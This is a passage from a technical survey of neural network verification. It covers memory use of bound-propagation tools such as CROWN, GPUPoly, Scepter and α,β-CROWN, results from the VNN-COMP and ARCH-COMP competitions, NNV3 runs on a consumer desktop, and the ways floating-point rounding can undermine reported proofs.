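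None of the seven entries ran on the V100 machine, so the 2025 results don't show how many instances the tools could have solved with 16 GB of graphics memory, let alone 8 GB.

### The size of a coefficient matrix

CROWN bounds each neuron by a linear function of the inputs, so in the simplest implementation it stores one coefficient for every pair of neuron and input. The small network's sums z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 need four coefficients: 1, 1, 1 and −1. With 32-bit numbers, which take 4 bytes each, the matrix for a layer needs:

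bytes = 4 × neurons × inputs

Any recent computer can hold a layer of 16,384 neurons over the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, which needs about 0.2 GB of memory, or 0.4 GB for separate upper and lower bounds.

VGG-16 is a much larger network that classifies photographs. Its input is 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. The first layer computes 64 values for every pixel and so has 3,211,264 neurons. The full matrix for this layer would take about 1.9 TB, 80 times the memory of a 24 GB card. The second layer is just as large, and a full matrix between the two layers would take 41 TB.

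### How verifiers shrink the matrix

Nearly all of those entries are zero because VGG-16 is a convolutional network, in which each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. In the first layer, the window is 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, so each neuron has 27 inputs. The layer also applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so a program can store them once.

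| Stored for VGG-16's first layer | Numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of neuron and input | 483 billion | 1.9 TB |
| The 27 inputs of each neuron | 87 million | 0.35 GB |
| Each shared weight once | 1,728 | 7 KB |

The last saving disappears at the first ReLU step because the backward pass multiplies each weight by the slope of the line that bounds the neuron's ReLU, and these slopes differ from neuron to neuron (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*). A weight w that two positions shared becomes w·λ1 at one position and w·λ2 at the other, so the program has to store both products.

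The windows also widen with each layer back towards the input. A neuron connected to three adjacent neurons, each connected to three adjacent inputs, depends on five inputs in total. In VGG-16, a second-layer neuron depends on 3 × 3 positions with 64 values each, or 576 first-layer neurons. After multiplication by the slopes, the coefficients for the whole second layer take 7.4 GB, which nearly fills an 8 GB card. At the input, each of these neurons depends on 5 × 5 pixels in three colours, so the coefficients take only about 1 GB.

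Near the end of the network the windows cover the whole picture, so sparsity no longer helps. VGG-16 has fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons there, and the coefficients of one such layer over the first layer take 53 GB. But each neuron has its own row in the coefficient matrix, independent of the others, so a verifier can process 512 neurons at a time in 6.6 GB, keep only their final bounds and reuse the memory for the next group. This takes longer because smaller groups make less use of the card's parallelism.

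A verifier can also skip rows. GPUPoly, presented in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020), first computes intervals for all neurons. It then runs the backward pass only for neurons that the intervals don't show to be stable, because a tighter bound would gain nothing for stable neurons.

### Memory during branch and bound

Branch and bound needs additional memory because α-CROWN stores a slope for every ReLU neuron, with a separate set of slopes for each bound it computes and each case it processes in parallel. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, whose weights take only 1.5 MB. Peak memory was 212 MB with batches of 512 cases and 1,537 MB with batches of 4,096. That is about 0.37 MB per additional case, so an 8 GB card should have room for roughly 20,000 cases at once.

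The owner of a smaller card can therefore reduce the batch, and the search then takes longer without failing. The peaks for other competition networks were also modest:

| Network | Setting | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 6 × 256 | 4,096 cases per batch, 10 rounds | 1.5 GB |
| Small vision transformer, 75,000 parameters | 78 cases, 10 rounds | 1.0 GB |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet, medium | 64 cases per batch, 5 rounds | 1.0 GB |
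| CIFAR-100 ResNet, large | proved before any splitting | 4.6 GB |

A ResNet, or residual network, has shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used server cards with 48 GB, but all these runs would have fitted into 8 GB. This is the best sign so far that competition networks of this size can be verified within an ordinary card's memory. However, the runs were short, and longer searches may need more memory. The figures also exclude main memory.

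### Splitting the network across several cards

In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin mainly tested whether two graphics cards can verify a network too large for one. They adapted two techniques for training large models to the software behind α,β-CROWN and ran them on pairs of A40 server cards.

Tensor parallelism on two cards puts half of every weight matrix and half of every coefficient matrix on each card. The test network had 4,096 input values and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and its weights take about 4 GB as 32-bit numbers. The test computed bounds on the network's output for changes of up to ε = 0.01 around 2,048 input points at once. Peak memory use was 26.8 GB with one card and 13.5 GB per card with two.

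In deeper networks, computing exact inner bounds would require the cards to exchange data at every step. The implementation instead uses intervals for some of these bounds, which caused the very loose results on the deepest digit classifier mentioned earlier.

The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage of the weights. Each card keeps half of them, fetches the missing half just before it processes a layer and deletes it afterwards. The arithmetic stays the same, so the bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single card. Peak memory use per card fell from 16.7 to 10.2 GB for a network with eight layers of 4,096 neurons, and from 14.8 to 9.8 GB for one with four layers of 8,192 neurons.

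Neither result helps much on ordinary hardware, which has at most one consumer card. The owner of a single card could in principle keep the weights in main memory and copy each layer to the card when the computation reaches it, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not test that. This would also save no memory in branch and bound, where the slopes take up nearly all of it. On the digit classifier with 4,096 cases, dividing the weights across cards raised peak memory use slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 MB per card.

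### GPUPoly in 2020

Müller and colleagues showed early on how much a single 16 GB card can do by running GPUPoly on a V100, the card in the smallest competition machine. GPUPoly computes DeepPoly bounds, which are as tight as those from CROWN with fixed slopes, and doesn't split the problem into cases.

On a convolutional digit classifier with 88,000 neurons and ordinary training, GPUPoly proved local robustness at ε = 8/255 for 8,885 of the 9,901 correctly classified images, with a median time of 0.27 seconds. A faster method that uses intervals for the inner layers proved it for none. On a CIFAR-10 network with 230,000 neurons and certified training, GPUPoly proved robustness at the same radius for 2,838 of 4,615 images, in about 5 milliseconds each. The interval-based method proved it for 1,672.

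The largest network was a ResNet with 34 layers and nearly a million neurons, for which a proof took about 35 milliseconds. This speed depends on skipping stable neurons. When Singh and colleagues ran GPUPoly on a ResNet34 with certified training, verifying an image took 0.41 seconds with skipping and 492 seconds with a full backward pass for every neuron.

GPUPoly also accounts for rounding errors, which few fast verifiers did at the time. It stores each coefficient as a small interval that contains the exact value. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations, so the figures for VGG-16 above would double with the same protection.

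### Scepter on ResNet50 and VGG-16

Storing only the nonzero parts of a matrix creates extra work before each multiplication. The program has to determine which parts to multiply together and what shape the result will have. The CPU usually does this while the GPU sits idle.

Singh and colleagues noticed that these decisions depend on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the input set. Their tool, Scepter, makes the decisions once in advance and generates a program that it can reuse for every later property of a network with that architecture. When computing DeepPoly bounds, Scepter copied data from the card back to the processor a median of zero times per batch, compared with 281 for auto_LiRPA, the library inside α,β-CROWN.

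All the runs below used one A100, a server GPU with 80 GB of memory, in a machine with 256 GB of main memory, and had a time limit of 1,000 seconds. Each property was local robustness around a test image. "Full pass" means computing DeepPoly bounds for every neuron, and "output only" means using interval bounds inside the network and a backward pass only from the output.

| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | Full pass, per image | Output only, per image |
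|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 0.004 | 0.0007 s | 0.00007 s |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet, large | 286,820 | 0.0039 | 1.7 s | 0.03 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet34 | 967,680 | 0.001 | 45 s | 0.13 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | 0.00004 | 190 s | 0.16 s |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | 0.000075 | 909 s | 2.4 s |

Singh and colleagues report that Scepter certified both ResNet50 and VGG-16, whereas α,β-CROWN ran out of graphics memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. The comparison is somewhat uneven because α,β-CROWN does more than compute DeepPoly bounds. But auto_LiRPA, running the same analysis as Scepter, also failed on both networks. It completed the less demanding output-only analysis on both, so computing tight bounds inside the network must have exceeded the limits.

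The radii are much smaller than one brightness step, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The radius for ResNet50 is about a hundredth of a step and the one for VGG-16 about a fiftieth, so neither region contains any other picture with 256 brightness levels. Such a proof covers tiny numerical differences, such as those between two ways of preparing the same picture, but it doesn't cover any change that an attacker could save in an ordinary image file. The result shows that the computation is possible for networks of this size, but it is little evidence of useful robustness.

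Scepter's results on the 80 GB A100 may not be reproducible on a 24 GB consumer card. Its full pass used on average 1.4 times less memory than auto_LiRPA's, a small reduction compared with the drop from 80 GB to 24 GB. Scepter chooses the size of its neuron groups to fit a memory budget, so a smaller card might finish with smaller groups. But VGG-16 already took 909 seconds of the 1,000-second limit on the A100. The guarantee that Scepter computes the same bounds as the general method also assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding errors on the card.

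How a network is trained also affects the analysis time. Singh and colleagues analysed two versions of a ResNet18 with 558,080 neurons. Skipping stable neurons cut the time from 8.0 to 0.15 seconds for the version with certified training, but only from 8.4 to 5.0 seconds for the one trained on adversarial attacks, even though the latter was analysed at a radius 25 times smaller. Presumably intervals left many more of its neurons unstable.

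For small networks verified by splitting the input set, the speed of the software can determine whether a proof finishes in time. Singh and colleagues tested this approach on 80 stability properties of a neural quadrotor controller, with a limit of 25 seconds for each. The procedure proved all 80 within 19 seconds each when Scepter computed the bounds, but solved 12 when auto_LiRPA did. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million input pieces per second.

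### Processor or graphics card

A graphics card isn't strictly necessary. The 2025 competition results show a processor-only entry in third place:

| Place | Tool | Graphics card | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | A10G | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | A10G | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | none | closed-source CEA licence |
| 4 | CORA | A10G | MATLAB |
| 5 | NNV | A10G, only for its statistical method | MATLAB |
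| 6 | nnenum | none | none required |
| 7 | SobolBox | none | none |

Kaulen and colleagues list PyRAT on the machine with 64 virtual cores, far more than a typical computer has, although the PyRAT team lists its hardware as "CPU and GPU". If Kaulen and colleagues are right, PyRAT came third without the GPU computation that its team describes for larger ReLU networks. The ranking also depends on how many benchmarks a team entered. PyRAT took part in all of them, while the CORA team names only nine. PyRAT's third place therefore shows that a CPU can be competitive across many benchmarks, but not that it is as fast as a GPU on any given instance.

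Müller and colleagues compared CPUs and GPUs more directly, since GPUPoly and the earlier CPU version of DeepPoly compute equally tight bounds. On the digit classifier with 88,000 neurons, a 14-core server CPU took 271 seconds per image and the V100 took 0.27 seconds. The V100 was at least 190 times faster on every network they tested.

Much of that gap came from the software. Singh and colleagues ran Scepter on four physical cores, about as many as a modest laptop has, and compared it with ERAN, a package that contains the older processor version. Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds 87 times faster than ERAN on average. It was also twice as fast as auto_LiRPA running on the processor. Someone without a graphics card therefore loses less speed than the 2020 figures suggest. However, each run could use up to 120 GB of memory, more than a typical personal computer has.

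### Licences and installation

Each of the five highest-placed tools of 2025 lists a licence that users must obtain for at least some benchmarks. Gurobi is a commercial solver, and CORA and NNV run in MATLAB, which is also commercial. α,β-CROWN can run many benchmarks without Gurobi. nnenum, which came sixth, uses a free solver by default and offers Gurobi as an option, so it is the easiest complete verifier in the table to obtain.

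Competition results don't reflect much of the installation work. The rules require each team to supply scripts that install its tool automatically and acquire any licence it needs. A private user has to install the tool and get the licence on a machine that the team never tested. The α,β-CROWN developers also keep a separate competition version and recommend the main version for everything except reproducing the competition results, so a new user will normally not run the code that won.

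GPUPoly is written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its own graphics cards, and α,β-CROWN's fast implementation also uses CUDA. If HotHardware is right that many of Steam's 16 GB entries are integrated graphics chips, the owners of those machines cannot use that memory for these programs.

### Runs on consumer hardware

None of these hardware studies took direct measurements on ordinary hardware. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used A40s, Singh and colleagues an A100, Müller and colleagues a V100, and the competition teams rented servers. Li and Nguyen used a consumer card, the RTX 4090, but in a workstation with a 64-core processor.

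For networks that fit into memory, a slower card mainly makes verification take longer. A card with a quarter of the speed takes about four times as long, the same increase that two more unstable neurons would cause in the worst case. An instance that takes five seconds on the A10G would then take twenty, well within a two-minute limit. One that takes a hundred seconds would time out unless the limit were raised to about seven minutes.

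## What has been proved within minutes on one machine

The best verifier in the 2026 competition, again α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 of the 3,373 main-track instances, refuted 1,182 and left 209 unsettled. Ladner and colleagues ran it on the rented machine with the 24 GB graphics card. The time limit averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per instance, depending on the benchmark. One machine therefore settled 94 percent of the instances within minutes, but proved only 59 percent.

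These totals depend heavily on how many instances each benchmark contributes. Nearly a third of the instances (1,080) come from safeNLP, a benchmark of very small sentence classifiers. The results for each type of network are more informative.

### Results by type of network

The table shows the best tool's result on each of eleven benchmarks. The first six rows are from 2026, and α,β-CROWN had or tied for the best result in all of them. The last five are 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues. A dash means the row gives only the total solved. Some time limits are averages.

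| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Solved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| cersyve, safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Collins RUL, convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | about 6 min | 45 | 17 | 62 | 0 |
| cGAN, image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | about 17 min | 8 | 12 | 20 | 1 |
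| CIFAR-100, ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 160 | 40 |
| CORA, fully connected | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 152 | 28 |
| safeNLP, fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | – | – | 1,080 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | – | – | 175 | 25 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | – | – | 125 | 75 |
| VGG-16, convolutional | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | – | – | 18 | 0 |
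| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 43 | 43 | 2 |

Most of the unsettled instances involve image classifiers, where thousands of inputs vary at once. Verifiers settle nearly all instances on networks with few inputs, including image generators with up to 68 million parameters.

### Small networks and industrial examples

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Some instances once took days or never finished, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and a new tool named Vibecheck each solved all 186 within the time limit. Bound propagation alone is not enough to do this. SuperSimple, which never splits an instance into cases, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. nnenum proved all 139 without a graphics card, though it ran on a server with 64 virtual cores.

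Vibecheck came second overall and proved 1,947 instances, 35 fewer than the winner. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Most of its methods were already known, such as zonotopes, integer programs and tuned ReLU slopes.

The safeNLP networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and sort sentences into two classes. One network recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. The benchmark uses generated variants of each sentence with typing errors, changed words or a new phrasing. A separate language model converts each variant into a list of numbers. The property holds for a sentence if the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all of that sentence's lists.

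The best tool of 2025 solved all 1,080 of these instances within 20 seconds each. A proof covers infinitely many points in a box, but not every rewording of the sentence, because a new one may fall outside the box. The verified network also excludes the language model that produces the numbers.

In 2026, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT joined α,β-CROWN in solving all twelve instances of the cersyve benchmark, whose proofs cover whole state spaces. PyRAT and CORA each solved eleven. Six of the twelve certificates hold, and the other six fail. The benchmark contains two certificates for each control task, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Perhaps the six that hold are the fine-tuned ones, but the published totals don't show which ones hold.

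The Collins RUL networks, from Collins Aerospace, estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from recent sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Others require it to move in the right direction when the readings shift, or to stay in an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for the other 17. nnenum was one of the seven, so verifying these industrial networks doesn't require a graphics card either.

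### Image classifiers

CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes. This benchmark uses two networks, with 19 and 21 layers. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 127 of 200 images and solved 160 in all, compared with 129 for the best tool of 2025. Part of the difference could come from the images, which the proposers select at random, but an increase of 31 probably also reflects better methods.

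Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers with certified training and measured how often α,β-CROWN succeeded for each one across a whole test set of 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and the wide version has more neurons per layer.

| Images and radius ε | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
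|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 8,354 | 6,604 | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 8,537 | 6,028 | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 5,719 | 3,549 | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 5,774 | 3,460 | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 4,121 | 2,781 | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 4,189 | 2,835 | 401 |

Altogether the verifier proved robustness for 25,257 of the 60,000 images and timed out on 2,994. The rest were either misclassified or had a counterexample nearby. Someone who can choose how to train a network can therefore get thousands of proofs. However, the networks for ε = 8/255 classify fewer than 60 percent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well over 90 percent for ordinary training.

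For the wide network at ε = 2/255, the 1,433 timeouts alone add up to more than 16 days of computing on one machine, compared with a day and a half for each network at ε = 8/255. The benchmark's description doesn't specify the hardware, so times on a personal computer may differ.

Kaulen then selected 60 of these images for the competition, deliberately including many that were slow to verify. With time limits averaging six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27, refuted 11 and left 22 unsettled.

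### VGG-16 and the vision transformers

The best tool solved all the VGG-16 instances but only 125 of the 200 vision transformer instances, even though VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters. The main reason is probably the set of inputs each instance covers. Every transformer instance allows all 3,072 values of the image to change by one brightness step, while the VGG-16 instances allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 values.

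Changing one pixel leaves most of the neurons in VGG-16 unchanged. In the first layer, the pixel affects at most 3 × 3 positions with 64 neurons each, or 576 of about 3.2 million neurons. The others keep exactly the values they have for the original picture, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate them. In the second layer, the pixel can affect 5 × 5 positions, or 1,600 neurons. The affected area keeps growing in later layers, but all the variation still comes from that one pixel.

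Image generators show the same effect. The cGAN networks generate an image of a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The only inputs that vary are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of 21 instances, although the largest of these networks has 68 million parameters.

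Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. For each part of the picture, an attention layer combines information from all the others, using weights that the network computes from the picture. The verifier therefore has to bound products of two uncertain numbers, as well as the exponentials that turn scores into weights. Splitting helps less with these operations than with a ReLU. Splitting the range from −1 to 1 at zero makes a ReLU exactly linear on each half, but x² remains curved on both, so more splits reduce the error without removing it.

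The transformer benchmark allows 100 seconds per instance, while the VGG-16 benchmark allows about 20 minutes on average. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, also removed instances that a simple bound could prove or a strong attack could refute. Nearly all of the 125 solved instances were therefore probably proved rather than refuted.

The 18 solved VGG-16 instances show that one machine with at most 24 GB of graphics memory can settle some properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but not that VGG-16 is robust to small changes across a whole picture. The result is hard to interpret further because the benchmark's description in the two competition reports doesn't include how many pixels vary in each instance, or by how much. The total also doesn't show whether the instance in which every value varies ended in a proof or a counterexample. Scepter's proofs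 for VGG-16 let every value vary, but only by far less than one brightness step.

### Why solved has to be split

A high share of solved instances can consist almost entirely of refutations. These help an engineer, who can examine the counterexamples and retrain the network, but only a proof shows that a network satisfies a property.

The traffic sign benchmark is the most extreme example of a high score without proofs. Its networks use mostly weights of +1 or −1, which makes them small and fast enough for simple devices in cars. The benchmark uses three pictures for each of three networks and allows every input value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably in brightness steps. The best tool of 2025 refuted 43 of the 45 instances and proved none, which counts as solving 96 percent.

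Nine of the instances have the smallest radius, 1. At most two of those nine are unsettled, so at least seven have a counterexample in which no input changes by more than 1. The results show that the networks are often not robust at the radii tested. They are weak evidence of how well verifiers can prove properties, because at most two of the 45 properties are true.

The CORA benchmark is less extreme. In 2025 the best tool proved 22 of the 180 properties and refuted 131. In 2026 the best tool proved 25 and refuted 127, so it solved 84 percent of the instances but proved only 14 percent.

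Finding counterexamples also requires much less sophisticated software. These are the 2026 totals for six of the thirteen tools in the main track:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner, but only 27 percent as many proofs. On CIFAR-100 it refuted 33 instances, as many as α,β-CROWN, and proved none. The proposers had already removed the images that plain CROWN could prove. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, refuted more instances than NeuralSAT but proved fewer than half as many.

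Counting proofs alone would be unfair to the verifiers, since nobody can prove a false property. A better measure leaves out the refuted instances. If a benchmark has N instances and the tool proves P and refutes R, at most N − R of the properties are true. The tool has therefore proved at least this share of the true ones:

P / (N − R)

The share is 139/139 (100 percent) for ACAS Xu, 127/167 (76 percent) for CIFAR-100, and 25/53 (47 percent) for CORA. For the whole 2026 main track it is 1,982/2,191 (90 percent), which is high partly because a few benchmarks of small networks contain many of the instances.

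The measure depends on the proofs and counterexamples being correct, and some of the tools' verdicts conflicted. It also does not measure how useful the true properties are. Robust training and a smaller radius both make more properties true.

### Networks that steer a physical system

Each decision a controller makes changes the situation in which it makes the next, so proving that a single decision is acceptable doesn't prove, for example, that a car keeps a safe distance. Closed-loop verification computes all the states that a system can reach under the network's control.

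Small errors in the bounds can grow at every step. Suppose a machine has one state x, which starts anywhere between 1 and 2, and the controller outputs u = −0.5·ReLU(x). Each step adds u to x:

new x = x + u

When x is positive, each step halves it, so an x that starts between 1 and 2 lies between 0.5 and 1 after one step and between 0.25 and 0.5 after two. Interval arithmetic ignores that u depends on x, so it combines every x between 1 and 2 with every u between −1 and −0.5 and gets a range from 0 to 1.5. After the second step its range is −0.75 to 1.5, more than twice as wide as the starting range, even though the true range has shrunk to a quarter of its starting width.

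Closed-loop tools avoid much of this by recording how the controller's output depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network with CROWN's linear functions and combines them with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an explicit limit on their error. If the result is too loose, it splits the set of starting states. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the machine being controlled, but it uses zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can represent curved sets.

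The yearly ARCH-COMP event compares such tools. For the 2026 edition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax to 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. These four show the size of the problems:

| System | Controller | Time covered | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | 10 |
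| Simple car model | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | 10 s | 50 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | in steps of 1 s | 1 per second |

In the cruise control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly brakes. The controller receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the following car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds, and outputs an acceleration. For the next five seconds, the distance must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. In the starting states, the position of the car ahead can vary by 20 units and each car's speed by 0.2.

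The simple car model has a different type of property, which requires the car to reach a small target region within ten seconds at nearly zero speed. Its starting set is much smaller, with each position coordinate varying by only 0.05. A proof from such a small set covers little more than one planned manoeuvre, although it also allows for a small unknown disturbance in the car's acceleration.

Another difficulty in collision avoidance is that the previous advisory determines which of the nine networks gives the next one, so a set of states may have to pass through several networks. After "clear of conflict", the pilot can also choose among three accelerations, so each second with that advisory triples the number of possible sequences.

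These controllers are tiny compared with the image classifiers. The car and cart problems cover only 5 to 20 seconds, but the cersyve certificates guarantee safety for any length of time.

The comparison between tools is slightly inexact because immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas in the benchmarks it acts at fixed intervals. According to the *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (2026), all the teams supplied their tools in containers with the necessary software already installed. This should make it easier for others to repeat the runs, including on a personal computer.

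### New architectures on a consumer desktop

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of NNV and reports measurements from a desktop that a private person can buy. It has a 24-core Intel processor, 64 GB of main memory and an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The machine is expensive but meets the definition of ordinary hardware.

NNV3 extends star sets to several new types of network and property. For video, a star set describes all the allowed changes to a sequence of frames. The test network classifies four-frame videos of handwritten digits. NNV3 proved robustness for 7 of 10 videos at each radius from 1/255 to 3/255, averaging about 36 seconds per video. It could not decide the other three because the bounds were too loose. Longer videos or larger frames would need more memory and time.

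The fairness tests used two small networks that classify people in census data. One property requires the classification to stay the same when only a sensitive attribute changes. The other requires it to stay the same even if the remaining attributes also change by up to ε. The table gives the share of people for whom NNV3 proved the property and the average time per person.

| What may change | 16 and 8 hidden neurons | 50 hidden neurons |
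|---|---|---|
| Sensitive attribute only | 89%, 0.8 s | 87%, 0.7 s |
| Other attributes too, ε = 0.01 | 87%, 0.9 s | 86%, 2.6 s |
| Other attributes too, ε = 0.05 | 69%, 2.2 s | 71%, 22 s |
| Other attributes too, ε = 0.10 | 22%, 5.5 s | 27%, 99 s |

Verifying a network with only 50 hidden neurons took more than 90 seconds per person at the largest radius, even on a fast desktop. More of the properties are probably false at a larger radius, so the falling share of proved properties doesn't by itself indicate a weak verifier.

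NNV3 can also account for changes in a network's weights, such as those caused by rounding them to save memory. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers, Tumlin and colleagues allowed every weight in one layer to change by 0.2 percent of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit numbers. NNV3 proved that the answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved it for 13. The proof covers rounded weights in that one layer, but not the rounded arithmetic of a device that computes with 8-bit numbers throughout.

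Graph neural networks, which process data about connected objects, are another addition. The test used three that predict voltages in a 24-node power grid. Tumlin and colleagues describe this as a demonstration of feasibility, not a study of how the method scales.

NNV3 used only its statistical method on one network, a small object detector called TinyYOLO. Each of three properties took 111 to 132 seconds and 9,230 sample runs. The results guarantee, with 99.9 percent confidence, that at least 99.9 percent of inputs drawn the same way as the samples give an output inside the computed set, so they don't count as proofs.

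Results on older benchmarks were mixed. NNV3 proved all 25 robustness properties of a small digit ResNet at every radius up to 8/255, in 6 to 35 seconds each. When tested on 20 ACAS Xu networks, its approximate method proved Property 3 for 10, refuted it for 3 and left 7 unsettled, taking 0.7 seconds on average. Its exact method settled only 11 and timed out after 15 minutes on each of the other 9. The three best competition tools settled every ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes, so the choice of algorithm mattered more here than the speed of the machine.

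On Oval21, a benchmark of convolutional image classifiers, NNV3 found counterexamples for 10 of 30 instances but proved none, even with a 15-minute limit. NNV came fifth in the 2026 competition, so a stronger verifier would probably prove more on the same desktop.

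## When a reported proof can be trusted

A reported proof depends on three claims, each of which can fail independently. The method must be sound for a network that computes with exact real numbers, the program must implement that method correctly, and the result must still hold on the machine that runs the network, which rounds every number it computes. For example, CROWN bounds a ReLU between straight lines, which is sound over the real numbers. A bug in the code that computes those lines could still lead to a false proof, and even a correct program proves the result only for the network with exact arithmetic.

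### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 (which is 2^24) but not 16,777,217. Suppose a neuron adds the three terms 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1, but the computed sum depends on the order:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line the machine rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216 and loses the 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same example for 64-bit numbers, where the limit is 2^53. A network's file doesn't fix the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software library and how parallel processors divide the work, and can even change from one run to the next.

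Verifiers also compute with rounded numbers, so a careful one rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. If it adds the three terms in the second order, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. This is correct for the exact network, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0, which lies outside it. If the verifier uses the first order, it has to enclose 16,777,217 between the neighbouring representable numbers, 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. It then gets [0, 2], which contains both results.

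Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns a network's exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output of the deployed network. They prove that interval arithmetic and related methods guarantee theoretical soundness but not, in general, practical soundness. A verifier could cover every possible result if it knew which order of addition gives the lowest sum and which gives the highest. But ten terms can be added in more than 34 million ways, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness. They know of no verifier that achieves it when the order can vary.

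The PyRAT team describes its tool as "maintaining floating-point soundness", and GPUPoly stores its coefficients as small intervals. Such precautions usually protect the bounds from the verifier's own rounding errors, but they don't account for rounding in the deployed network. Even a verifier that used exact arithmetic throughout wouldn't account for it. Szász and colleagues show that someone who knows the deployment machine can make a network behave differently on it than the verified model does.

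### Two sets of scores for 2025

VNN-COMP's organisers don't know the right answer for most instances. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Kaulen and colleagues found that this check was unreliable in 2025 because rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They hadn't noticed this problem in earlier years.

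The organisers therefore scored the whole competition twice. Under zero tolerance, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine. Under the small tolerance, it is also valid if it misses a violation by no more than 1e-6.

Both rules can misjudge a proof. In the small network, y reaches its maximum of 2 at the input (1, 0), so the small tolerance would count a correct proof of y ≤ 2 as wrong. With zero tolerance, a false proof goes undetected if the only known counterexample fails on replay.

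These are the totals for the regular track, which contains the benchmarks that at least half of the teams voted for:

| Tool | Incorrect results, zero tolerance | Incorrect results, 1e-6 | Credited proofs, zero tolerance | Credited proofs, 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
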